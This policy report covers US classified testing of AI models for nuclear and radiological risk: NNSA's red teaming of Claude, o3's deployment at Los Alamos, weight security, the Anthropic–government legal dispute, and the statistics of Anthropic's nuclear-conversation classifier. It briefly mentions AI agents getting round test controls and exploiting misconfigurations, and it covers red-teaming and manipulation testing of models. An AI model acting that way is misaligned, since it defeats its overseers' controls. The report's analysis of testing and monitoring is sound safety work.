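### Whether a convening body adds anything

Anthropic's work with NNSA is also the best argument that developers and agencies don't need an intermediary, since the two dealt with each other directly and produced a working safeguard. A direct agreement also limits how many people have access to the company's unreleased model and the agency's secrets, which suits both sides.

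But Anthropic had advantages that many developers lack. It was already preparing Claude for government use with Amazon Web Services and was keen to have the test done. A smaller company would have to work out which agency to approach, find a sponsor for its site clearance, and repeat much of this for each subject. One agreement with an office whose job is to deal with developers could save such a company a lot of time.

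A shared forum could also improve the tests. A model might, for example, help an intruder break into a nuclear site's network and steal files. NSA's staff can judge the intrusion, while NNSA's can judge what the intruder could do with the files. If each agency has its own agreement with the developer, each may see a moderate risk and neither may notice that the two add up to a serious one. NSA's staff would still need the Energy Department's permission to see any weapons data, with or without TRAINS. Even agencies studying separate dangers can't combine their results unless they know they tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards removed. CAISI is well placed to arrange this, but no public record shows that it has.

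Some evidence suggests that the taskforce's members can work together. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, NSA's renamed centre and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction, such as getting round the controls on a test. The advice includes assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. All three bodies belong to TRAINS, but they published under their own names rather than the taskforce's. Writing unclassified advice together is also far easier than jointly running a secret test.

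The evidence on the other side is no stronger. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that an unnamed White House official had given "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department as a reason to move CAISI's leadership closer to the White House. The official was defending a plan to take three of the centre's senior people and, in Reuters's account, did not mention TRAINS. If anything, the complaint implies that coordination is worth having and that Commerce is the wrong place for it.

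NSPM-11 is a more serious challenge to CAISI's position. The White House gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop their own partnerships with AI companies. It told them to avoid interfering with each other but didn't appoint anyone to ensure they did. If agencies made more deals directly with companies, a convening body would be more useful because there would be more to coordinate, but it would also be easier to bypass.

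The government could settle much of this without revealing secrets by publishing how long companies waited between offering a model and the start of a classified test, with and without CAISI's help, and how many of CAISI's evaluations included staff from another agency. For now, there is a reasonable case that a convening body improves access, particularly for developers without Anthropic's connections. It may plausibly lead to better findings too, but no public test result supports that claim.

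## How a model is installed on a classified network

For a classified test, the model must run on a computer where testers may enter secret questions and which has no connection to the public internet. The developer can either install the model in a cloud that a company such as Amazon already runs for secret government work or carry the weights to a government-owned machine. NNSA tested Claude in a cloud. The weights of OpenAI's models were carried by hand to the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, although the laboratory wanted the models for research rather than for a test.

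### Installing a model in a secret cloud

Amazon Web Services rents out computers in clusters of data centres that it calls regions. It runs separate regions for secret and top secret work, which defence and intelligence agencies already use, according to ClearanceJobs. An agency with an account in one of these regions has approved computers from the start, so most of the remaining work is bringing in the model's files. The details for Claude are not public, but the usual steps are:

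1. The developer packages the weights with the software that runs them and any filters that should work alongside the model.
2. Cleared staff check the files for malicious code and move them into the region, either on a disk or over a link that carries data in one direction only.
3. The cloud company loads the model onto its computers and opens it to the agency's account.
4. Testers send questions from terminals on the same network, and the answers stay on that network.

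Amazon's Top Secret region was the obvious place for NNSA's pilot. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two models were available to intelligence agencies through the marketplace Amazon runs for them. One was Claude 3 Sonnet, the model NNSA tested first, so NNSA and the intelligence agencies may have used much the same installation.

An agency can have a private copy of a model in a cloud without holding the weights. In May 2024, for example, Sandia National Laboratories set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions, as Sandia Lab News reported.

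### Carrying the weights to Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network, for use by all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) identified the model only as "o1 or another o-series model" and said that Microsoft would take part in the deployment.

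Joshua Keating wrote in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2 April 2026) that an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. This appears to be the original report of the delivery. Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, doesn't give a source for it, and the laboratory's own announcements don't mention it.

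Keating writes that Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025, three months after the delivery, and that scientists used the model for a wide range of research in the meantime. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on 28 August only that the move had happened "earlier this year". If Keating's dates are right, the weights went onto a machine that wasn't yet doing classified work, so the guards were protecting OpenAI's property, not government secrets.

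Moving the machine cut off several unclassified research projects. This is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

Neither company's contract is public, so the following comparison is partly an inference from how each kind of installation works.

| | Claude in Amazon's Top Secret cloud | o3 on Venado |
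|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Amazon, on Anthropic's behalf | Los Alamos, on a government machine |
| Who can read prompts and answers | The agency, and possibly Amazon's cleared administrators | The laboratories' users and administrators |
| How a new version arrives | Anthropic sends it to the region, where several agencies can use it | Someone makes another delivery |
| Whether the developer can monitor use | Not from its own systems | Not from its own systems |
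| What may leave the network | Material that has passed a classification review | Material that has passed a classification review |

### What the developer can no longer see

A developer can watch for misuse across all accounts on its public service. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned the accounts. It could do so partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

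This kind of monitoring doesn't work on a disconnected network. A conversation classifier installed beside the model can still block answers, but its alerts can't reach the developer, and uncleared staff couldn't read the conversations even if the alerts got through. Someone in government has to monitor the conversations instead.

OpenAI kept a smaller role at Los Alamos. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. A cleared researcher could object to a proposed project, but wouldn't necessarily see what users typed once the project began.

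The loss of monitoring matters less in a test than in everyday use, because testers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. Without it, they can still find out whether the model gives a harmful answer and whether a filter on the same network stops it, but not whether the company would have noticed a suspicious customer after a few questions and closed the account.

### What may leave the network

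Prompts, answers and logs stay on the network until an authorised person has reviewed them. NNSA's list of warning signs is the only material from the Claude tests known to have reached Anthropic's uncleared staff.

The model's weights may also have to stay on the classified network. This is unlikely to be a problem if testers only ask the model questions, because that doesn't normally change the weights and the developer still has the original. But if the model is trained further on classified data, the new weights may contain some of that data, and the developer might then be unable to take back its own improved model.

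The weapons laboratories are already training their own models across sites. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype built with federated learning, which lets several sites train one model without pooling their data. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to the other two. Software averages the three sets of weights into one model, which is the starting point for the next round. To make this possible, the laboratories put their rules for managing data and transferring weights into a single memorandum. Si Hammond, an NNSA programme director, said the agency would need to "consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets. Each round of retraining would make a laboratory's model less like any that developers sell to the public.

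### Why an installed copy ages

A disconnected copy of a model stays the same until someone brings a replacement, whereas a public service can switch to a new model overnight. Venado's copy of o3 arrived in May 2025. In August, Los Alamos announced that o3 was running, and OpenAI released GPT-5. By December, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to its vice president Kevin Weil in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). After seven months, the copy was three named releases behind. Keating mentions no later delivery in an April 2026 article.

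At the same event, Brian Spears, the director of AI at Lawrence Livermore, described how much AI models' ability in physics could change in a year. In late 2024 he had asked o1-preview about a shock wave passing through a steel bar, then made the problem harder until it needed a professional simulation. The model recommended Hydra, an export-controlled Livermore program that had taken Spears three years to learn, but it couldn't run Hydra or any similar program.

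A year later Spears worked with a newer model on how burning spreads through fusion fuel. This time the model wrote and ran code as they worked, and Spears estimated that they did months of work in a few hours. The first results were noise, and the model's output described its simulation as "toy but useful". Still, a tester with only the 2024 model would have missed an ability that matters in a field close to weapons physics.

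Much of that improvement came from letting the model run code. An isolated copy can do that only if someone has installed a suitable workspace beside it, and it can't search the web.

The copy may be a different model from the one the public uses. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national-security customers (Washington Technology, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that only people who work in classified environments can use them. A test of Claude Gov might reveal little about how the public Claude handles the same question.

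Because of these differences, an old model without tools will probably look less dangerous in tests than the current public one, while a model with reduced safeguards will look more dangerous than the version ordinary customers use. The results for the reduced-safeguard model may still fairly represent what a determined attacker could get.

Testers could estimate the gap between the classified copy and the public model by giving both the same unclassified questions. If the scores are close, the classified test results are more likely to hold for the public model. If the public model does much better, the testers need a newer copy.

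Such updates are easier when the model is installed in a cloud, and NNSA changed models during its pilot. But every new version still has to be moved onto the classified network, and the testers have to repeat their work on it.

### NNSA's cloud for Restricted Data

In June 2026, NNSA announced an Amazon cloud that it described as the first with "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data, which presumably means that a single approval covers the whole weapons complex. The cloud connects laboratories, plants and other sites that had largely kept their secret computing separate. ClearanceJobs expects it to replace some of the physical transfers of data between sites.

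This could remove two obstacles to testing. NNSA could install a model once and let specialists at several laboratories question the same copy, so their results would be comparable. They could also keep questions and marked answers containing weapons data next to the model. It isn't clear how the Claude pilot dealt with weapons data, because approval for top secret material doesn't automatically cover Restricted Data. The pilot may have had a narrower approval, or the testers may have kept such data out of their questions.

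The cloud can only handle data classified up to "secret", so any test that needs top secret weapons data has to happen elsewhere. NNSA hasn't said that it will use the cloud to test models for danger. Biden's order to build facilities for such tests was no longer in force when the cloud opened.

NNSA's announced uses for the cloud include its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump ordered in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. According to the headline of Scoles (2026), *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, the programme's first public challenges "point straight at nuclear weapons". NNSA's administrator wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the agency would use Genesis to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production.

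### What Venado is evidence of

Public accounts of Venado almost entirely describe how it is used. The laboratory listed "effective guardrails against biological threats" among its subjects, which could conceivably include safeguards for AI models, but nothing in the announcement suggests a test of o3. Keating found scientists using it from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it".

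OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory have worked together on testing, but separately from this installation. Before the Venado agreement, the laboratory described a planned uplift test in which experts would carry out standard laboratory procedures using harmless materials, with help from GPT-4o. The researchers wanted to measure how much the model improved the experts' accuracy and the share of tasks they finished. In January 2025, OpenAI hoped the new partnership would lead to similar work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

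Scientists who use a model for weapons research will learn something about its knowledge of the subject. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the laboratories' federated-learning project at Sandia, said that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because they lack access to the laboratories' specialised data. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that falls short for a professional weapons scientist could still help someone who knows far less. He was also speaking about commercial models in general, without citing scores or versions.

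Companies' claims to have been first can mislead in the same way. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company with models on the government's classified networks and at the national laboratories. Scientific American traced the first use of a language model inside classified systems to late 2024, when Claude became available on a platform run by the software company Palantir. NNSA had already been testing Claude for months by then, so the date of first use depends on whether testing counts. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements to put models on its classified networks also concern use rather than testing.

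### Whether weights belong on government machines

A weapons laboratory has guards, cleared staff and computers that outsiders can't reach over the internet, so OpenAI's own systems would probably have been an easier target for someone trying to steal o3. Keeping the model on the laboratory's computers also helps testers, because nobody outside can change it halfway through a test or withdraw it when the results look bad.

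The developer keeps its original, so even a well-guarded copy gives thieves one more place to try. Weapons laboratories are also natural targets for foreign spies, and a developer has no independent way to tell whether someone inside has copied the model. Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes, in a store that Keating saw, because the data is too sensitive for any accessible network, even an isolated one. A model that researchers at three laboratories use from their desks can't be kept off a network in this way.

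The theft of a model with reduced safeguards may be only slightly more dangerous than the theft of one with full safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards become "effectively meaningless" once users have a model's weights. He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights, but a thief would also have them.

The theft of a model also does less harm as the model ages. The Chinese company Moonshot claims that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is roughly right, a thief would now gain very little from stealing an older model such as o3. The theft of an unreleased model would do the most harm, and unreleased models are also most in need of testing.

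For tests, an approved cloud therefore seems the better choice where one exists. The weights stay with a company that may already hold them for other customers, new versions are easier to deliver, and the company can delete the copy afterwards. Hand delivery makes more sense when researchers need the model to work alongside simulations on a particular supercomputer, as they do on Venado, but questioning a model about weapons doesn't require a supercomputer.

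## Nuclear and radiological testing by US weapons experts

Once Claude was running in a top secret environment, NNSA's staff could ask it about nuclear weapons and compare the answers with what the government knows. Public accounts of this work come mostly from Anthropic, with short statements from NNSA officials. These accounts cover the dates, the general purpose and two of the models, but none of the results.

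### What NNSA tested

In November 2024, Axios reported that testers wanted to make sure Claude 3 Sonnet wasn't sharing dangerous nuclear information and to find out whether people could abuse Anthropic's models for purposes such as developing weapons. Red teaming, in which weapons scientists try to draw secrets out of a model and assess its answers, suits the first aim. The second requires measuring uplift, or how much the model helps someone develop a weapon, which usually means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic mentioned a comparison group when they announced the work, so the tests may not have measured uplift directly.

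NNSA's spokesperson on the project was Wendin Smith, whose job covered counterterrorism and counterproliferation (stopping other states and groups from getting weapons). This suggests that NNSA cared about who might misuse the model as well as whether its physics was right. Anthropic says that NNSA's own staff did the red teaming and that the Energy Department's national laboratories, which it doesn't name, helped build the conversation classifier that followed. Weapons designers from Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore may well have taken part, though neither organisation has confirmed it.

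The pilot was due to end in February 2025. Anthropic later described a year of red teaming, which, if exact, means the testing continued until about April. In August 2025 the company said it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, but it didn't say which models they covered. NNSA may therefore not have examined every new Claude model before its release.

It also isn't clear whether NNSA received a model with reduced safeguards, which could make a large difference to the results. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A weapons scientist using the commercial version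 would probably have met refusals too, and would have learned more about Claude's refusals than about its knowledge.

The test questions, the number of testers and the scores are secret. The comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its predecessor may be the most useful missing result, since the same agency tested both within about a year. A large improvement on weapons questions would have been a reason to worry about later models, even if neither of these was dangerous.

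Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025 it offered to share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That approach could help other developers block dangerous conversations, but not find out what dangerous information their own models can produce.

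The classifier's existence doesn't show that Claude did alarmingly well in the tests. Anthropic says the red teaming informed NNSA's list of warning signs, so the testers evidently learned something about how to recognize a worrying conversation. They could have learned much of that even from a model that gave wrong answers, because a user's questions can be worrying regardless of the reply.

Some people at Anthropic may know more than the company has published. The court found that the Defense Department granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. However, that clearance alone wouldn't entitle anyone to see Restricted Data.

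### Nuclear weapons and radiological devices

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction. It couldn't destroy a city, but it could contaminate a district, frighten many people and require an expensive cleanup.

The materials for a nuclear weapon are also harder to get than those for a radiological device. Governments make plutonium and highly enriched uranium in large, expensive plants and guard their stocks closely. Hospitals and factories use other radioactive materials every day, usually with much lighter security. A nuclear weapon also takes far more engineering skill to build than a radiological device.

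A model could therefore be nearly useless to someone building a nuclear weapon but still help someone planning a radiological attack. If testers gave both subjects a single score, poor answers about weapons could hide useful answers about radiological devices. Smith spoke of "nuclear or radiological risks" together, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic explained how much of the pilot dealt with each.

Secret knowledge probably matters less for grading answers about radiological devices. They have no closely guarded design comparable to a warhead's, so a radiation-safety specialist without a clearance can judge much of the content of a model's answers. The secrets are more likely to concern security, such as which sites are poorly protected and which shipments the authorities would detect. Officials can classify such weaknesses under Executive Order 13526, but many would fall outside the Atomic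 Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data. NNSA might therefore find radiological results easier to discuss with a developer than nuclear weapons results.

### What a developer can test without NNSA

Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, told Axios that the government has "unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks". She limited this claim to certain risks, and a developer can still test a good deal without cleared staff.

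One way to test a model's nuclear knowledge is to give it textbook exam questions on reactor physics, radiation protection and nuclear safeguards (the inspections that check whether civilian material stays in civilian use). A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that struggles with reactor physics is unlikely to solve harder problems in weapon design. A high score is much less informative, because many nuclear engineers would do well on the same questions and very few of them could design a weapon.

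These tests also stop being useful as models improve, because they can't measure further progress once a model answers nearly every question correctly. By then, the developer has more reason to worry about weapons. If the developer wrote harder questions about weapons, an engineer who worked out the answers might produce information that the Energy Department considers Restricted Data, and would have no reliable way to check the answers.

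A developer could instead give a model difficult problems in unclassified physics that require similar skills. Brian Spears's exercise at Lawrence Livermore on burning fusion fuel shows how much such a problem can reveal about a model's ability to write and run simulations. Such a problem wouldn't show whether the model knows which simulations a weapon designer needs.

| What the tester wants to know | What a developer can do alone | What it needs from NNSA |
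|---|---|---|
| Does the model know published nuclear science? | Mark its answers from textbooks | Very little |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Send requests and count the refusals | Advice on which requests matter most |
| Could it help with a radiological device? | Consult radiation specialists without clearances | Knowledge of security gaps and detection |
| Could it help design a nuclear weapon? | Try related problems in open physics | A judgement on whether its answers are right |
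| How much would it help with a whole project? | Compare people's work on harmless steps | A judgement on which steps are hardest |

Developers can test the newest version of a model with all its tools, which NNSA can't do on an ageing, isolated copy. A developer's test can therefore show that a model has changed enough for NNSA to re-examine it, but it can't replace NNSA's judgement of the answers.

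### Other safety work at the national laboratories

The uplift test that Los Alamos planned with OpenAI was about biology. By January 2025, a division of the laboratory was studying how scientists could safely use models such as GPT-4o in bioscience, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

Watching experts carry out harmless procedures with a model's help comes closer to measuring uplift than anything in the public accounts of NNSA's work on Claude, but nuclear testers would find this method hard to copy. Many biological techniques are the same for harmless and dangerous organisms, so researchers can watch people practise them safely. Some steps towards a nuclear weapon also have harmless equivalents, such as machining an ordinary metal part, but a tester would need to know how closely the substitute resembled the real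 task, and that information might be secret.

OpenAI's partnership also covered work on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war. Company researchers with security clearances were to decide whether a project was acceptable. This kind of review is different from testing how much the model could help someone build a bomb.

In April 2026, Lawrence Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office launched Mjölnir, a system for testing AI models used in the energy industry. Utilities, grid operators and other users upload a model, attack it, and measure how easily they can manipulate it or make it leak information. They can run the same attacks on several models and compare the results, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

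Mjölnir is mainly meant to protect the organisation that uses a model, whereas NNSA tested Claude to protect other people from Claude's users. The two concerns overlap when a model has been trained on secret data. If the weapons laboratories train models on classified datasets, as NNSA intends, they will need to know whether users could extract facts that their access doesn't cover.

### Whether information is what stops bomb-makers

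NNSA's tests are most useful if a model's knowledge could bring someone closer to having a nuclear weapon. Smith told Axios that NNSA's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". The reasoning is that many relevant facts are public but mixed with false and irrelevant information. A model might pick out the right facts and put them together, and only someone who knows classified information could tell that it had.

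The main objection is that a bomb-maker also needs material and engineering skill, and a chatbot can't supply either. Even a perfect design can't be built without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The engineering is hard for governments too. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 about the "unforgiving engineering requirements" of thermonuclear warheads, which take years to develop. His agency already has the designs, material, factories and decades of test data. If development still takes NNSA years, missing information can't be the only obstacle for a group that has none of these.

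But the comparison with NNSA is a little unfair, because American warheads must survive flight, last for decades and work reliably, while a terrorist group might settle for something much cruder. In the same article, Williams also gave a reason to think AI could make some of the engineering easier. NNSA scientists combined AI with 3D printing to create Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. He claims the combination can produce solutions in a fraction of the usual time and at a fraction of the usual cost. Aires Tide is not a weapon, and Williams was promoting his agency's work, but his example makes it harder to assume that AI can't help with the engineering.

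Making nuclear material also requires knowing how to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, so the Atomic Energy Act protects knowledge of the production process as well as weapon designs. A state with its own scientists and industry could make more use of this knowledge than a small group could, so NNSA's testers need to consider who is asking. An answer that is useless to an amateur could save a national programme months.

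A second objection is that commercial models don't have weapons secrets, as Siva Rajamanickam pointed out in Homeland Security Newswire. A model is therefore unlikely to simply repeat a secret design, though a capable one might still work out part of one from public physics. A model may also do badly on weapons questions because it never learned the material, so a low score doesn't show that its safeguards work or that the testers tried hard enough.

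A model's errors also matter, because someone without a weapons programme has few ways to check its advice and one serious mistake could ruin the project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, that figure rises to about 82%. In real projects, people catch some mistakes and some steps are far harder than others, but a modest improvement in accuracy could still make an unreliable model useful. Only testers who know the right answers to weapons questions could measure that improvement.

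The objections are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot alone will enable a small group to obtain a nuclear weapon, but weaker reasons to stop testing. How much a chatbot's information would help depends on which steps are hard and which facts are already public, and NNSA is better placed than almost anyone to judge both. The objection about materials is weaker for radiological devices, because suitable material is easier to find.

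### Testing after the supply-chain designation

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Trump's order affected NNSA more directly than the Pentagon's designation did, because NNSA is part of the Energy Department. Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. On 6 March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that an NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement didn't mention the red teaming.

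Officials could have read the order's ban on use as covering NNSA's tests of Claude or as leaving them out. NNSA's staff have to run Claude to test it for danger, but they don't rely on it for their work. There is a good argument for exempting such tests, since the public can still use Claude after the government stops. The Energy Department could have ended its other dealings with Anthropic separately. Under the Genesis Mission, for instance, Anthropic sought to give the department's researchers access to Claude and to a team of its engineers.

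Hegseth's instructions could also have affected the tests indirectly, because he told military contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, which had helped prepare Claude for government use, sells computing to defence agencies. Private contractors run the weapons laboratories; Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 2 March that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using the model.

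Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, named the Energy Department and its secretary, Chris Wright, among the defendants. The complaint gave several examples of agencies that had cut ties with the company or had reportedly told staff to stop using Claude, but did not include the Energy Department among them.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and that the designation broke the statute Hegseth had relied on. Some agencies won on particular claims because they had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. A contract review like the one NNSA described in March might count as an interim measure.

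Hegseth had made a second designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court had meanwhile issued a permanent injunction in its own case, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

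The surviving designation doesn't appear to forbid NNSA from testing Claude, but neither the court rulings nor the news coverage of the dispute establishes whether NNSA continued to do so. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the evaluations were continuing, six months before Trump's order.

There is some indirect evidence that testing could have continued after Trump's order. US intelligence agencies still worked with Anthropic after the order, in the Mythos exercise that Finley reported in June 2026. The California court noted in August that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in "an array of sensitive contexts". If security agencies could work with Anthropic during the dispute, NNSA probably could too. But their cooperation is only weak evidence about NNSA, because the intelligence agencies were getting help with their own computers, while a nuclear risk test offers no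 such immediate benefit to the agency that runs it.

The dispute also left the government in an awkward position on safeguards. The appeals court's majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, yet NNSA had spent part of 2025 helping the company detect dangerous nuclear conversations on its public service. Claude Gov differs from the public version, since the California court found that its monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene. Even so, a developer might reasonably wonder whether a safeguard that one department supports will count against it in another.

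Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced Mythos model, in June 2026, during the six-month phase-out. If NNSA stopped testing in March and waited for the August ruling, even that temporary halt would have left it with no results for Fable 5 when the public began using it. Williams said in June that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

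## Building a filter for nuclear-weapons conversations from secret findings

NNSA's red teaming of Claude led Anthropic to build a conversation classifier from the agency's list of warning signs, and the public can examine this safeguard in some detail. Tests on an isolated network can show what a model is able to tell someone, but the classifier runs on the public service, where it may catch people who are actually asking for that information.

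Anthropic's short announcement gave only the filter's 96% accuracy figure. A longer technical post explains how the company and NNSA built the filter and how it performed in the test and on real conversations.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built the filter

NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs (risk indicators) and some example prompts. Anthropic's staff were allowed to read the list, but it isn't public, so outsiders don't know how long it is or how specific the indicators are.

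Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. The company compares it to a spam filter but doesn't say what kind of program it is. It could be a model trained on labelled examples to tell the two kinds of conversation apart, or a general language model that receives the indicators as written instructions and decides whether each conversation matches them. Staff can revise the second type by editing the instructions, but a small trained model is usually cheaper to run on a busy service.

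To test the filter, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels were known. NNSA had to keep some of its information secret, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

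Anthropic ran these prompts through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the filter's scores matched the expected labels. The company revised the filter in response to their comments, and the two organisations repeated the cycle. Anthropic then began running the filter on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

A few corrected labels on broad subjects would reveal almost nothing about NNSA's secrets, but hundreds on narrow subjects might show what NNSA most wants to protect. NNSA therefore had a reason to keep its list of indicators and its comments general, though this probably made the filter less accurate, since general indicators tend to match more innocent conversations.

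Published accounts differ on what the filter does when it detects a concerning conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it can block such conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". That example is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic treats nuclear energy as a harmless topic. The technical post describes the filter flagging conversations for further review but doesn't mention blocking them.

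### What the test figures mean

In the test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were therefore harmful prompts that it labelled benign. (Axios at first reported these errors the other way round, as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the story.)

Anthropic didn't publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The misses were 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were harmful. For example, 12 misses among about 230 harmful prompts, plus about 85 harmless prompts, would fit all the published figures.

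Overall accuracy depends heavily on this mix. A program that labelled every prompt harmful would have scored 73%. If half the prompts had been harmless, Anthropic's filter would have scored 97.4% without being any better. On real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate. The detection rate and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations flagged) are therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

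The accuracy and detection rate both come from a small sample. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 96% accuracy on 300 prompts, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/300), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 98%. For the detection rate, measured on about 230 prompts, the range is roughly 92% to 98%.

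The filter flagged none of the 85 harmless prompts, but the test can't rule out that it wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 30. If the filter flags a fraction *f* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of *n* prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 85 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.5%, which is therefore the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 95% confidence. If all 300 prompts had been harmless and the filter had flagged none, the upper bound would have been about 1%.

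These calculations probably make the test look more precise than it was. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, so many of them may be variations on a few themes, and 300 similar prompts provide less information than 300 unrelated ones. The company also revised the filter after seeing its results. Anthropic doesn't specify in the post whether it used new prompts in each round. If it reused the same ones, the final score would partly reflect corrections made for those prompts.

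Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the filter as well as to test it, although the company's post mentions them only for testing. If Axios is right, the filter may have been trained on material very similar to what was used to test it.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

Anthropic writes that nuclear conversations are "rare but high-stakes". Conversations in which someone is trying to develop a weapon must be much rarer, so even a low false-positive rate is a problem.

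Suppose that people have a million conversations with a model about nuclear subjects, and that ten of these come from someone seriously pursuing a weapon. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the filter would flag nine or ten of those ten. If it also flagged 3.5% of the harmless conversations, the highest rate compatible with the test, it would raise about 35,000 false alarms, or around 3,700 for each real case it caught. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,000, or around 105 for each real case.

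If a fraction *p* of conversations are real cases and the filter detects a fraction *d* of them, it raises *f*(1 − *p*)/(*dp*) false alarms for each real case it catches. The table uses the same detection rate throughout.

| Harmless conversations flagged (hypothetical) | False alarms per real case caught, if 1 in 1,000 is real | False alarms per real case caught, if 1 in 100,000 is real |
|---|---|---|
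| 3.5% | 37 | 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 11 |

The top row is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower, but the test can't distinguish between the rows. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have had to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without the filter flagging any. NNSA's staff could hardly have checked that many by hand.

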